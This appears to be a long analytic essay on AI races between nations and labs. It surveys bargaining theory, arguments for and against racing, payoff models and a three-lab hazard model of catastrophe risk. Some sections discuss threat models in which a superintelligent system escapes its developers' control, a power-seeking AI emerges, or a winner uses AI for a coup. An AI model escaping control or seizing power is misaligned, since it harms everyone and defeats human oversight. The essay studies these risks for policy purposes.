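Sometimes the sides are dividing a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, and Fearon reports that one of the main reasons was fear that Stalin would use them to press for more. A share of the world's AI chips would raise the same fear, because its owner could use them to build stronger AI.

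*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Spending money now to show good faith would prove little, since an aggressive government would spend it too and wait for its chance. Breaking a public promise would damage the country's reputation, but a country that could overrule everyone might no longer need a good one. Even if the current government is sincere, its aims may change as domination comes within reach, and another government will eventually replace it.

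There are partial remedies. Fearon notes that a rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could grow in step so that neither could ever win outright. AI systems could perhaps enforce the terms, though this is untested.

Patell and Guest add that rivals may not need complete reassurance, because they may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse one, or they may expect to catch up later. In that case, a modest increase in trust could be enough to prevent an attack. It might not be enough for a settlement, in which a faction must give up its own attempt to win and rely on someone else to deliver its share.

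### Stakes that are hard to divide

Fearon argues that rivals can bargain even over a prize that seems impossible to share, such as a throne, by compensating each other with something else, taking turns, or drawing lots. Mafia families apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell agrees that when fighting is destructive, there is room for a bargain over such prizes, but he thinks the real obstacle is trust, because whoever loses the draw can still start a war.

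People are also reluctant to sell what they consider sacred. Tomasik notes that offering them money seems to make them even less willing to compromise, though they are more open to exchanging one sacred value for another. To reach a settlement, religious or ideological factions might therefore have to exchange guarantees about what each holds most sacred rather than offer money.

A few agents might prefer to gamble. Tomasik imagines one that wants to turn all available matter, M, into a single happy brain, and believes that the brain's value grows with the square of its size. All the matter is worth M² and half of it only M²/4. An even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2, twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, and Fearon doubts that many national leaders have had preferences of this kind, with Hitler a possible exception. Drawing lots would suit these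 agents because it keeps the gamble without the losses from fighting, but it again depends on the loser accepting the result.

A government that expects any surviving rival to attack it eventually may also value half the world at much less than half as much as all of it. This is again the problem of trusting a rival's promises, and a settlement the government could trust would solve it.

### A deliberately low estimate

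In *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Tomasik tries to estimate the benefit of compromise. He imagines two superpowers with slightly different values. The future will contain an amount of suffering X if one of them controls it and 1.02X if the other does, so with even odds the expected amount is 1.01X. He supposes that a compromise would lower this to 1.009X, a reduction of about one part in 1,000.

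Tomasik then multiplies this by a series of low guesses, including a 5% chance that advanced AI captures human values at all and a 10% chance that a huge worldwide effort could turn competition into compromise. He also allows for a 35% chance that efforts to promote cooperation backfire. On these numbers, one person working for one year would remove about 6 × 10⁻²¹ of all future suffering. The future could be so large that this would still prevent 60,000 years of suffering.

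That total deserves little weight. Tomasik shows that changing a single guess, about whether people today could influence such a vast future, raises it to 6 billion years, and he warns against comparing it with ordinary estimates of what charities achieve. The reduction of one part in 1,000 is also an assumption, though it sensibly reflects how little rivals with similar values gain from blending them. But the calculation leaves out what rivals would lose by fighting, which could be far larger in a race that risks catastrophe.

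### Trade between value systems, and threats

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill see much more to gain from dividing the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks how the future could come close to the best one possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will agree on what that is, so they place more hope in trade between people with different moral views. For example, one group might want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, and another might want as much happiness as the universe can hold. If the first took the Milky Way and the second took all the other galaxies within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent AI might help by finding such bargains and writing contracts that nobody could break.

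Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much less from trade between groups that always consider twice the resources twice as good. Such groups could still gain by making something they both valued, such as minds that were very happy and very wise. But if each group has an exact idea of how matter is best used, a compromise may satisfy neither. For example, two religions that value worship but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

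More people may come to think this way as they grow richer, because people tend to satisfy their easily satisfied wants first. That would weaken Tomasik's argument from different wants just as the resources being divided became enormous. Factions would still gain just as much from avoiding a fight.

Threats are the greater danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. If bad things matter more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, most of the value of the future could disappear even if people used only a small fraction of its resources to carry out threats.

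If each faction's share depends on its power, factions have a reason to make threats. In Fearon's example, if state A raised B's cost of war from $20 to $40, war would be worth $10 to B, and A could demand as much as $89. Unbreakable contracts could make this problem worse by letting a faction commit to carrying out a threat.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth and are unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They still consider trade the most likely route to a near-best future, provided that power does not become too concentrated. MacAskill guesses that humanity, if it survives, will achieve 5% to 10% of the value it could.

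## The case for racing to win, and the reply that it defeats itself

In a settlement, the likely winner of a race would give up part of the prize. Some people think the United States and its allies should refuse to settle, because the prize is too dangerous to share with an authoritarian rival. The best-known version of this argument is Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of a longer essay on the next decade of AI that has reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington.

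### Why losing could be permanent

Aschenbrenner illustrates a decisive advantage with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years could give an equally lopsided advantage. He thinks such a lead would probably defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and automated factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

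An authoritarian government could also turn this power on its own people. Every past dictator has needed soldiers and police officers, who might mutiny. Robots would obey, and AI could watch each citizen for signs of disloyalty. Dictatorships have always ended sooner or later, but Aschenbrenner fears that this one would not. If nobody could ever undo a rival's victory, it would seem nearly as bad as catastrophe.

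Aschenbrenner rests his case for racing on wanting a world that can keep experimenting and correcting its mistakes, rather than on the superiority of American values. He says he does not know what the right values are. This argument is more appealing than plain nationalism, but it counts against total victory by anyone. He admits that any winner would feel a "terrible temptation" to impose its own plan, and he can only hope that the United States would resist it.

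Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, because AI will probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. His view of China, the main rival, had not softened by early 2026. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he ranks China second in AI and considers it the country most likely to overtake the United States.

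### Why restraint looks unsafe

Aschenbrenner expects China to compete hard once its government takes AGI seriously. In the decade before he wrote, China built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could probably power larger data centres. It could also steal the technology. He thinks an insider could explain the most important algorithms in a one-hour call, and a spy who copied a finished model would save China from having to train its own.

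Aschenbrenner also doubts that a treaty would hold. When Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. A treaty eliminating all warheads would have been much less stable, because the first side to cheat could have dominated the other. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way, since a few months of secret work might give one side a decisive advantage. Governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see what they could gain by building it first.

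Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they fairly present another argument for speed. Researchers may learn most about aligning powerful models by studying powerful models, and they hope to hand much of the work to AI systems soon. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research, and would reduce risk less than it seems to.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner takes misalignment seriously and thinks a comfortable lead is perhaps the only hope of dealing with it. With a lead of two years, but not two months, a country could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or switch much of its computing power to alignment research, and still finish first. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. He agrees with the critics that a close race would be ruinous, even for a narrow winner.

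Aschenbrenner would have Washington offer its rivals a deal once an American victory was clearly coming. Washington would leave their governments alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept safety rules and give up building their own. This is a kind of settlement, but it would come when the rivals have no choice, whereas Forethought advised settling before anyone knows who is ahead.

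The 2013 model gives some support to the idea that a lead encourages caution, since a leader that knows it is far ahead takes fewer risks than one with a close rival. But the lead in that model comes from talent and money. A team that widened its lead by skipping precautions would be giving up the safety it hoped to gain.

Amodei's 2024 plan, which he calls an "entente strategy", would put a coalition of democracies in the lead instead of one country. The coalition would protect its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and be better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment the Soviet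 Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. In a May 2026 policy paper, his company, Anthropic, still hoped that democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with China.

Amodei makes a separate argument about companies, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes its safety techniques for others to adopt, and its good practices attract staff and customers whom competitors also want. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

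If he is right, the 2013 model overstates the danger from companies. In that model, precautions only slow a team down. On his account, they also attract better engineers, which raises the team's capability and reduces the benefit of cutting corners. The effect should be strongest for precautions that job applicants can see and that require little sacrifice. It seems less likely to persuade a competitor to pause for six months.

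Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Karpf objects to leaving the pace of AI to an industry that polices itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. In September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race among companies and preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion market.

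### The weapon that threatens its owner

The case for racing holds only if a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as catastrophe, restraint by one side would let the other win, and the leader would use its lead to be careful. The physicist Max Tegmark replies in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy would harm American security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

Katzke and Futerman developed this kind of reply most fully in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. From these assumptions, they conclude that a racing state would have to get past three dangers before it could benefit from winning.

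The earliest is war. China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. It could use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid such an attack:

- **The rival does not realise what superintelligence could do.** In that case it is not racing, and the United States has no reason to hurry.
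- **The United States hides the project.** This would be difficult, because outsiders can observe construction, electricity use, chip purchases and the movements of researchers.
- **The rival thinks it can still win.** It would think so only if the race were close, and a close race leaves no time for caution.

Aschenbrenner's own advice makes the problem worse. He wants American laboratories to lock down their secrets so that China cannot steal them. If they fail, China keeps pace and the lead disappears. If they succeed, China can no longer catch up by stealing and has more reason to attack, because a lead long enough to leave time for safety work is also long enough to frighten a rival.

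Aschenbrenner sees part of this, and expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". The generous deal he proposes is meant to give a losing rival a better option than striking. But the rival would have to trust a promise from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it, and this same difficulty causes wars when power shifts quickly.

Researchers disagree about how likely an attack would be. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly went to war, but its players did not face the losses of a real war. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, are more doubtful. They think many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They would expect more danger if an intelligence explosion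 were visibly under way. Even without one, a race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman's first bullet also leaves out the possibility that matters most to Aschenbrenner, that China is slow to react now but will react later. The United States could then have a reason to hurry before China had a reason to attack. It would have to hurry quietly, however, and supporters of racing have published their plans for military superiority.

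### Losing control, at home and of the machine

The next danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing increase this risk, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. An AI strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be strong enough to defeat those of the country that built it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI that powerful.

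They also think the assumptions make loss of control more likely, because the very fast improvement that a decisive advantage requires would leave the least time to check whether existing control methods still work.

The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the point about likelihood is weaker. Rapid improvement leaves less time to solve alignment, but that time could still be enough. If alignment turned out to be easy, a country could go through an intelligence explosion quickly and keep control throughout. Experts are divided on this. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

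The last danger is that whoever controls the superintelligence after a successful race could use it to stage a coup. That company, project leader or group of security officials would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the system would need to refuse unlawful orders, as a soldier should. Deciding which orders are unlawful would take legal and political debate, and a hurried secret project would have no room for it.

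This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who feared a Chinese victory because nobody could correct it. An American junta with an obedient robot army would be no easier to remove. Amodei partly concedes this in the essay that Axios quotes, where he lists AI companies as the next level of risk after authoritarian governments. Supporters of racing can still answer that a democracy might keep its leaders in check, which a dictatorship has already failed to do. That answer is reasonable, but it claims only that tyranny is less likely after an American victory than after a Chinese one.

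### Why they call it a trust dilemma

These three dangers are why Katzke and Futerman gave mutual restraint a payoff of 10 and racing alone only 2, with 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. A state does not know what its rival will do, so suppose it believes that the rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p to it. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 + p. Holding back is better as long as

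10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

So an 11% chance that the rival will hold back is enough. The payoffs are only illustrative, so the exact figure means little, but the low threshold shows why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work with imperfect inspections. A state can tolerate considerable doubt about whether its rival will hold back when mutual restraint is far better than any other outcome.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma more gradually, by adjusting the prisoner's dilemma. They cut the payoff for racing alone to 3 and, because of the added danger, lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. Even then, racing does at least as well as holding back, whatever the rival does. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, chiefly because cooperation could make AI safer and reduce the risk of war. With those numbers,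 a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in three. Their conclusion therefore depends on the value of cooperation as well as the danger of racing.

Katzke and Futerman can skip these steps because they assume that states care above all about survival. If both sides hold back, both survive, and a state would gain little more by winning. Any real chance of war, loss of control or a coup then makes racing while the other side holds back a worse choice than holding back too.

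Governments usually want more than survival. Suppose a government values a safe victory at 1, ruin at 0, and mutual restraint somewhere in between. If war, loss of control and a coup each had a 10% chance of ruining a state that raced alone, its chance of avoiding all three would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A government that valued mutual restraint at 0.8 would hold back, and one that valued it at 0.6 would race. If each risk were only 3%, the chance of success would be about 91%, and both governments would race.

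A leader who believes, as President Trump wrote, that "whoever wins AI, wins" probably places a fairly low value on restraint. The same is probably true of a leader who wants AI's medical benefits soon or expects any agreement to collapse within a few years. The critics can persuade such a government only by showing that the dangers are substantial, while small dangers are enough to persuade a government that wants only to survive.

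### A smaller prize than it looks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the value of winning. They doubt that a narrow lead would be decisive, and they point out that following takes fewer resources than leading. A competitor can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, or steal the better model outright. On a five-level scale of computer security, they put AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and only level five would reliably keep out a determined and well-funded state.

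An intelligence explosion might still give one country a wide lead. But the faster AI improves, the more likely people are to lose control of the leading system, and in that case no country has an advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several problems that a winner would face even if its AI were perfectly aligned. The AI's owners could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, or rapid change could bring down one social system after another. People might also gradually hand over power to AI because each firm or agency that did so gained an advantage. Solving these problems takes laws, treaties and public argument, which faster AI progress would not speed up much.

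Critics of racing also answer the claim that safety research needs powerful models. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they learn less from each. Much safety research also consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and those tests are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails one.

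Aschenbrenner would probably accept this last point, since it is why he wants a two-year lead. The disagreement is about whether anyone will have that lead when the test comes back positive.

### Racing against people who may not be racing

All of these arguments for speed depend on somebody else racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American organisations created almost all of the story of a race between the two powers, and that technology companies did much of the lobbying. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. It has loosened its export controls several times and allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

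The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races already, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with no effective regulation of either. Part of this disagreement is over the word "race", which Ferguson uses for fast, unregulated competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a competitor is racing only if its main aim is to reach AGI before anyone else. China's apparent lack of interest should reassure Washington only a little, because public statements are poor evidence about secret programmes.

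If China is not yet racing, American racing could prompt it to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races gives its rivals a new reason to race and convinces them that mutual restraint is hopeless. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 forum essay, argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival, as Aschenbrenner does, also makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

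In September 2026, China's commerce ministry responded with hostility to Amodei's plan to slow AI down, in which he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry would object to chip controls in any case, so we can infer little from its response about what China will do with its own AI programme. But the response does suggest that Beijing does not think an American lead makes everyone safer.

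Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but a government may be 80% or 90% sure, and under their final payoffs it should race even at 80%. Their argument works best early, while a state can still influence its rival's plans.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that although many groups are building AI as fast as they can, this does not prove that speed is good for them. Similarly, people playing chess as hard as they can are not in a chess tournament if the only prizes are for checkers. Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, compares the groups to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether a given horse contains treasure or soldiers.

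The distinction matters because people use the claim that AI is a race to justify endangering others and to argue that asking competitors to slow down is pointless. Both arguments work only if going fast is each competitor's best move, and the fact that everyone is hurrying doesn't show that it is.

The Trojan horse comparison makes holding back alone look safer than it is. The soldiers in the horse sacked only Troy, but a misaligned superintelligence would threaten every faction, including those that refused to build one. A faction therefore has more to gain from an agreement that nobody builds one than from holding back alone.

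### Whether anyone would keep a lead and use it

Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to gain a long lead, protect it from spies and then use a good part of it for safety work. If each step had a 50% chance of success, given success at the one before, the plan would have a one-in-eight chance of working. The real odds are unknown, but this calculation shows how a plan can sound plausible at every step and still be unlikely to work.

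The evidence that such a lead exists is poor. In May 2026, Anthropic hoped that democracies would have a commanding lead by 2028, which implies that they did not have one yet. The measures it favours, such as export controls and action against distillation, widen a lead without cutting any precautions at home. This makes them easier to defend than simply speeding up AI development, although they do nothing to reassure China.

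Using a lead to make AI safer may be harder than gaining one. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would care about making superintelligence safe, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. A leader that underestimates the danger has no reason to give up some of its lead to reduce it.

A national lead also may not give individual companies time to pause. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, its leading company might be only weeks ahead of the next American one. That company could not stop for six months without losing its place. To use the national lead, the government would have to slow all the American developers at once, which would require the kind of common rule that supporters of racing tend to distrust.

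The most persuasive new evidence for racing would be a leader that gave up months of its lead to fix a safety problem and was still ahead afterward. It would also help if laboratories showed that they had kept determined state spies out for a year or more, or if control methods kept working on models much stronger than the ones researchers designed them for. Proof of a secret Chinese crash programme would weaken the hope that American restraint could prevent a race, though it would not make superintelligence any easier to control.

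Failures of control that persisted in stronger models despite serious efforts to fix them would most strengthen the critics' case. The break-in at Hugging Face is a small example, but one incident cannot show a trend. Their case would also be stronger if stolen models kept wiping out the leader's advantage, or if Chinese spending on AGI jumped after American announcements about winning. So far the evidence against a long, secure lead is stronger than the evidence that a superintelligent system would escape control. That should trouble supporters of racing who rely on a two-year lead, because Aschenbrenner himself expects the race to go badly if the lead is short.

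## How much racing raises the risk of catastrophe

These arguments do not show how much danger haste itself adds. Racing would matter little if it lowered a developer's chance of keeping control from 90% to 89%, but a great deal if it lowered that chance to 40%. The 2013 model of the race cannot settle this because, in the model, a team that skimps on safety overtakes its rivals but AI arrives no sooner. The effect of speed depends on what would happen in the extra months that a slower developer takes.

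### Three effects of speed

The *hazard* is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe during that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as living on a planet that an asteroid could hit, and it accumulates while the condition lasts. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and waiting does not add to it. For AI, *state hazard* is the danger per month of using a system of a given capability. *Step hazard* is the danger per unit of capability gained of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows.

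Speed reduces exposure to state hazard. In the example above, getting through the dangerous period in six months instead of 12 would cut the probability from 11% to about 6%. Step hazard stays the same if a developer takes the same steps in less time. But speed also gives safety researchers less time to learn, so a faster developer reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge, which makes both hazards larger. Racing is more dangerous overall only if the added risk from this lost knowledge outweighs the reduction from shorter exposure.

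In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, AI that is ahead of the available safety methods remains dangerous while both firms pause.

### A race between three labs

The economist Li Gan models all three effects together in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. At full speed, 50% goes to research on stronger AI and 5% to research on safety, and the takeoff takes 18 months.

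Compute doubles every six months, and by the end of the period AI makes research ten times as productive as at the start. The first half of the capability scale therefore takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. Gan places three quarters of the danger in those last 3 months.

At any moment,

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual 5% adds about 1.03 to S. This multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36, so knowledge gained early goes on protecting people when AI is much stronger.

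Three such labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of everything the industry stands to gain. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The labs value a payoff 0.25% less for each month they have to wait. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three hoped to gain.

If the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that gives every lab the same research share, set at the level that is best for the three labs together. The takeoff then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%. If every lab also had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance would be 4.1%.

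This common rule is close to a freeze. Each lab would put just 0.06% of its compute into capability research, and the takeoff would end within six years only because compute keeps doubling. After 69 months each lab would have nearly 2,900 times its starting compute, so 0.06% of that would be more than its original stock. If such a strict rule discouraged companies from buying chips, the takeoff would last much longer.

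A milder rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would lower the risk by 28 percentage points, to 47%. The next 39 months of delay would lower it by another 41 points. On these numbers, much of the benefit comes from a delay that governments could conceivably impose.

### The prize and the neglected risk

Gan distinguishes two reasons why the labs go faster than the common rule would allow. First, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. Second, each lab bears only a third of the loss that its speed may cause, and ignores the two thirds that fall on its rivals.

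To see how the two combine, suppose a lab could arrive one month sooner. It would gain 0.25% from the shorter wait and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, a total of 2.75%. Because it counts only a third of the danger, it will give up this gain only if the month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least three times as much, about 0.083. At the racing speed, that is roughly the difference between a 75% and a 73% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, no lab gets ahead of another, and the labs together would accept a month of delay to lower cumulative hazard by 0.0025.

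Removing only the contest lowers the threshold to 3 × 0.0025, or 0.0075. If the contest remains but each lab counts all the danger it creates, the threshold falls to 0.0275. The table gives the results for this version and for a second one in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| | Research share, 75% case | Risk, 75% case | Research share, 25% case | Risk, 25% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
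| Racing | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% | about 8% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% | about 10% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% | 0.72% | 4% |

In the 75% case, removing the contest while labs still neglect some of the danger they create closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs already count all of that danger, removing the contest closes only another 39% of the original gap. The figures differ because the two causes multiply each other. The neglected risk triples whatever a lab gains from speed, so each cause has much less effect without the other. Averaging the two figures attributes 65% of the gap to the contest, but this is only a convention for dividing up an effect that depends on both causes.

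In the 25% case, the contest's share is 69% if it goes first, 20% if it goes second and 44% on average. When the danger is smaller, a weaker contest is enough to explain the same racing speed. Takeoff under the common rule is still very slow, at about four years, but there are only 21 percentage points of risk to remove instead of 69.

### Assumptions, and where they break

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and none of them was measured. In the same example, the project guesses that the risk would be 40% if outside assessors estimated how dangerous each company's work was and the government set a limit. Gan treats this 40% as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and uses it to calculate how quickly safety research reduces danger, so much of the estimated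 benefit of delay depends on a guess about a different policy.

Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and he sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore cannot show that the real contest is this strong. It does show that if delay were as valuable as he assumes, impatience and neglected risk alone would not explain such speed.

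Even this conclusion requires the labs to believe in the danger. If they thought the risk at full speed was below about 12%, they would spend at least half their compute on research even without a contest. He cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. He reasonably argues that the risk from a fast takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. But a lab's leaders act on their own estimate, and if theirs is 5%, taking away the prize would not slow them down much.

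The fit also fails if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed. The same danger is then concentrated in less time, so each month of delay adds more exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, the longer exposure from a month's delay adds 0.064 to cumulative hazard, compared with 0.026 in the 18-month version. The benefit of extra knowledge is about 0.11 in both. A lab whose rivals spent 50% on research would then do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as it could.

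This weakens the 50% figure more than it weakens the case against racing. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, labs race at maximum speed in a nine-month takeoff and face a 77% risk, compared with about 10% under the common rule. The model also fails to reproduce the 50% figure if state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the danger, or if a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49%. A slower takeoff doesn't cause this problem. If a full-speed takeoff takes 36 months, the common rule lasts 84 months and lowers the risk to about 4%.

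The case for slowing down depends most on what safety researchers learn. If their work taught them nothing useful, delay would only prolong the danger, and the labs would go at full speed even under the common rule. The model also excludes any danger after the takeoff, on the assumption that an AI still under control by then could help align its successors.

### Whether going faster could be safer

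Aschenbrenner, who made the case for an American lead, also wrote *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) with the economist Philip Trammell. They argue that people who care about civilisation's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with the case where all hazard is state hazard, meaning it depends only on the level of technology. Advancing twice as fast then halves the time spent at each level, which halves the cumulative hazard. Stopping for good would be the worst choice, because any constant hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. Each year might be safer than a year today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

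Growing wealth strengthens the argument because richer people value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall, as some kinds of pollution do when a country develops. This can give civilisation a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls faster than it does with logarithmic preferences. In one example, the chance of long-term survival is 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

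The result for step hazard is much less clear. If doubling the speed of progress exactly doubles the danger per month, speed doesn't change the total danger, because the danger lasts half as long. Going faster increases the total if the monthly danger more than doubles, and reduces it if the monthly danger less than doubles. A good government would respond to faster progress with stricter precautions, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this can make speed safer in more cases. They add that stricter precautions would probably not have this effect in some other plausible models.

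They also give an example in which faster technological growth makes catastrophe certain. Let the hazard be A/(1 + t)², where t is time and A is the level of technology. Later technologies are more dangerous, but safety measures improve over time at the same rate however fast technology advances. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

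Gan makes a similar assumption about safety, that researchers add the same amount of knowledge each month whether AI is weak or strong. Much of the disagreement is therefore over the factual question of whether safety improves mainly with time or with technology. The case for speed is better if strong AI systems end up doing most alignment research, while pacing makes more sense if safety depends on outside testing, legislation and treaties, which take months or years however capable the AI is.

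Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument does not support racing, even on its own assumptions. They assume that every technology speeds up equally, whereas a race speeds up AI capabilities ahead of the methods for controlling them. They also assume that someone sets safety policy well, but a developer that gains time by dropping precautions changes that policy. They accept that slowing down could reduce total risk if policy failed badly enough and for long enough. Three labs that each ignore two thirds of the harm they might do look like a bad enough failure, though it may not last long enough.

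In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against a permanent halt, but it does not justify unlimited speed, because AI companies could already be going faster than the safest rate.

### Spending safety gains on speed

Better safety methods should reduce the danger at any given speed, but they also make going faster less risky, which encourages labs to speed up. If safety research in Gan's model became 25% more productive and the labs kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. For improvements of up to 100%, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

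Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every lab has to use 25% of its compute for safety, the labs take the extra compute from their customers and raise capability research to the remaining 75%. The risk falls meaningfully, to 54%, but is still far higher than under the common rule.

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lets users explore whether a safety breakthrough that everyone knows about would always make AI safer. A small change to the 2013 model shows that it might not. The original model assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes disaster, and two full enemies settle on a 50% risk at μ = 1. If a breakthrough makes such an AI safe 20% of the time with no loss of performance, precautions add a fifth less protection than before, so the teams cut more of them and the risk rises to 60%. The race becomes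 safer than it was before the breakthrough only if an AI built without precautions is now safe more than half the time.

A breakthrough that instead halved how much precautions slow a team down, without changing the dangers, would do much better. Both teams would take full precautions, and the risk would fall to zero. It therefore matters whether safety researchers make careless development less dangerous or careful development faster. The forum post *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* cautiously concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

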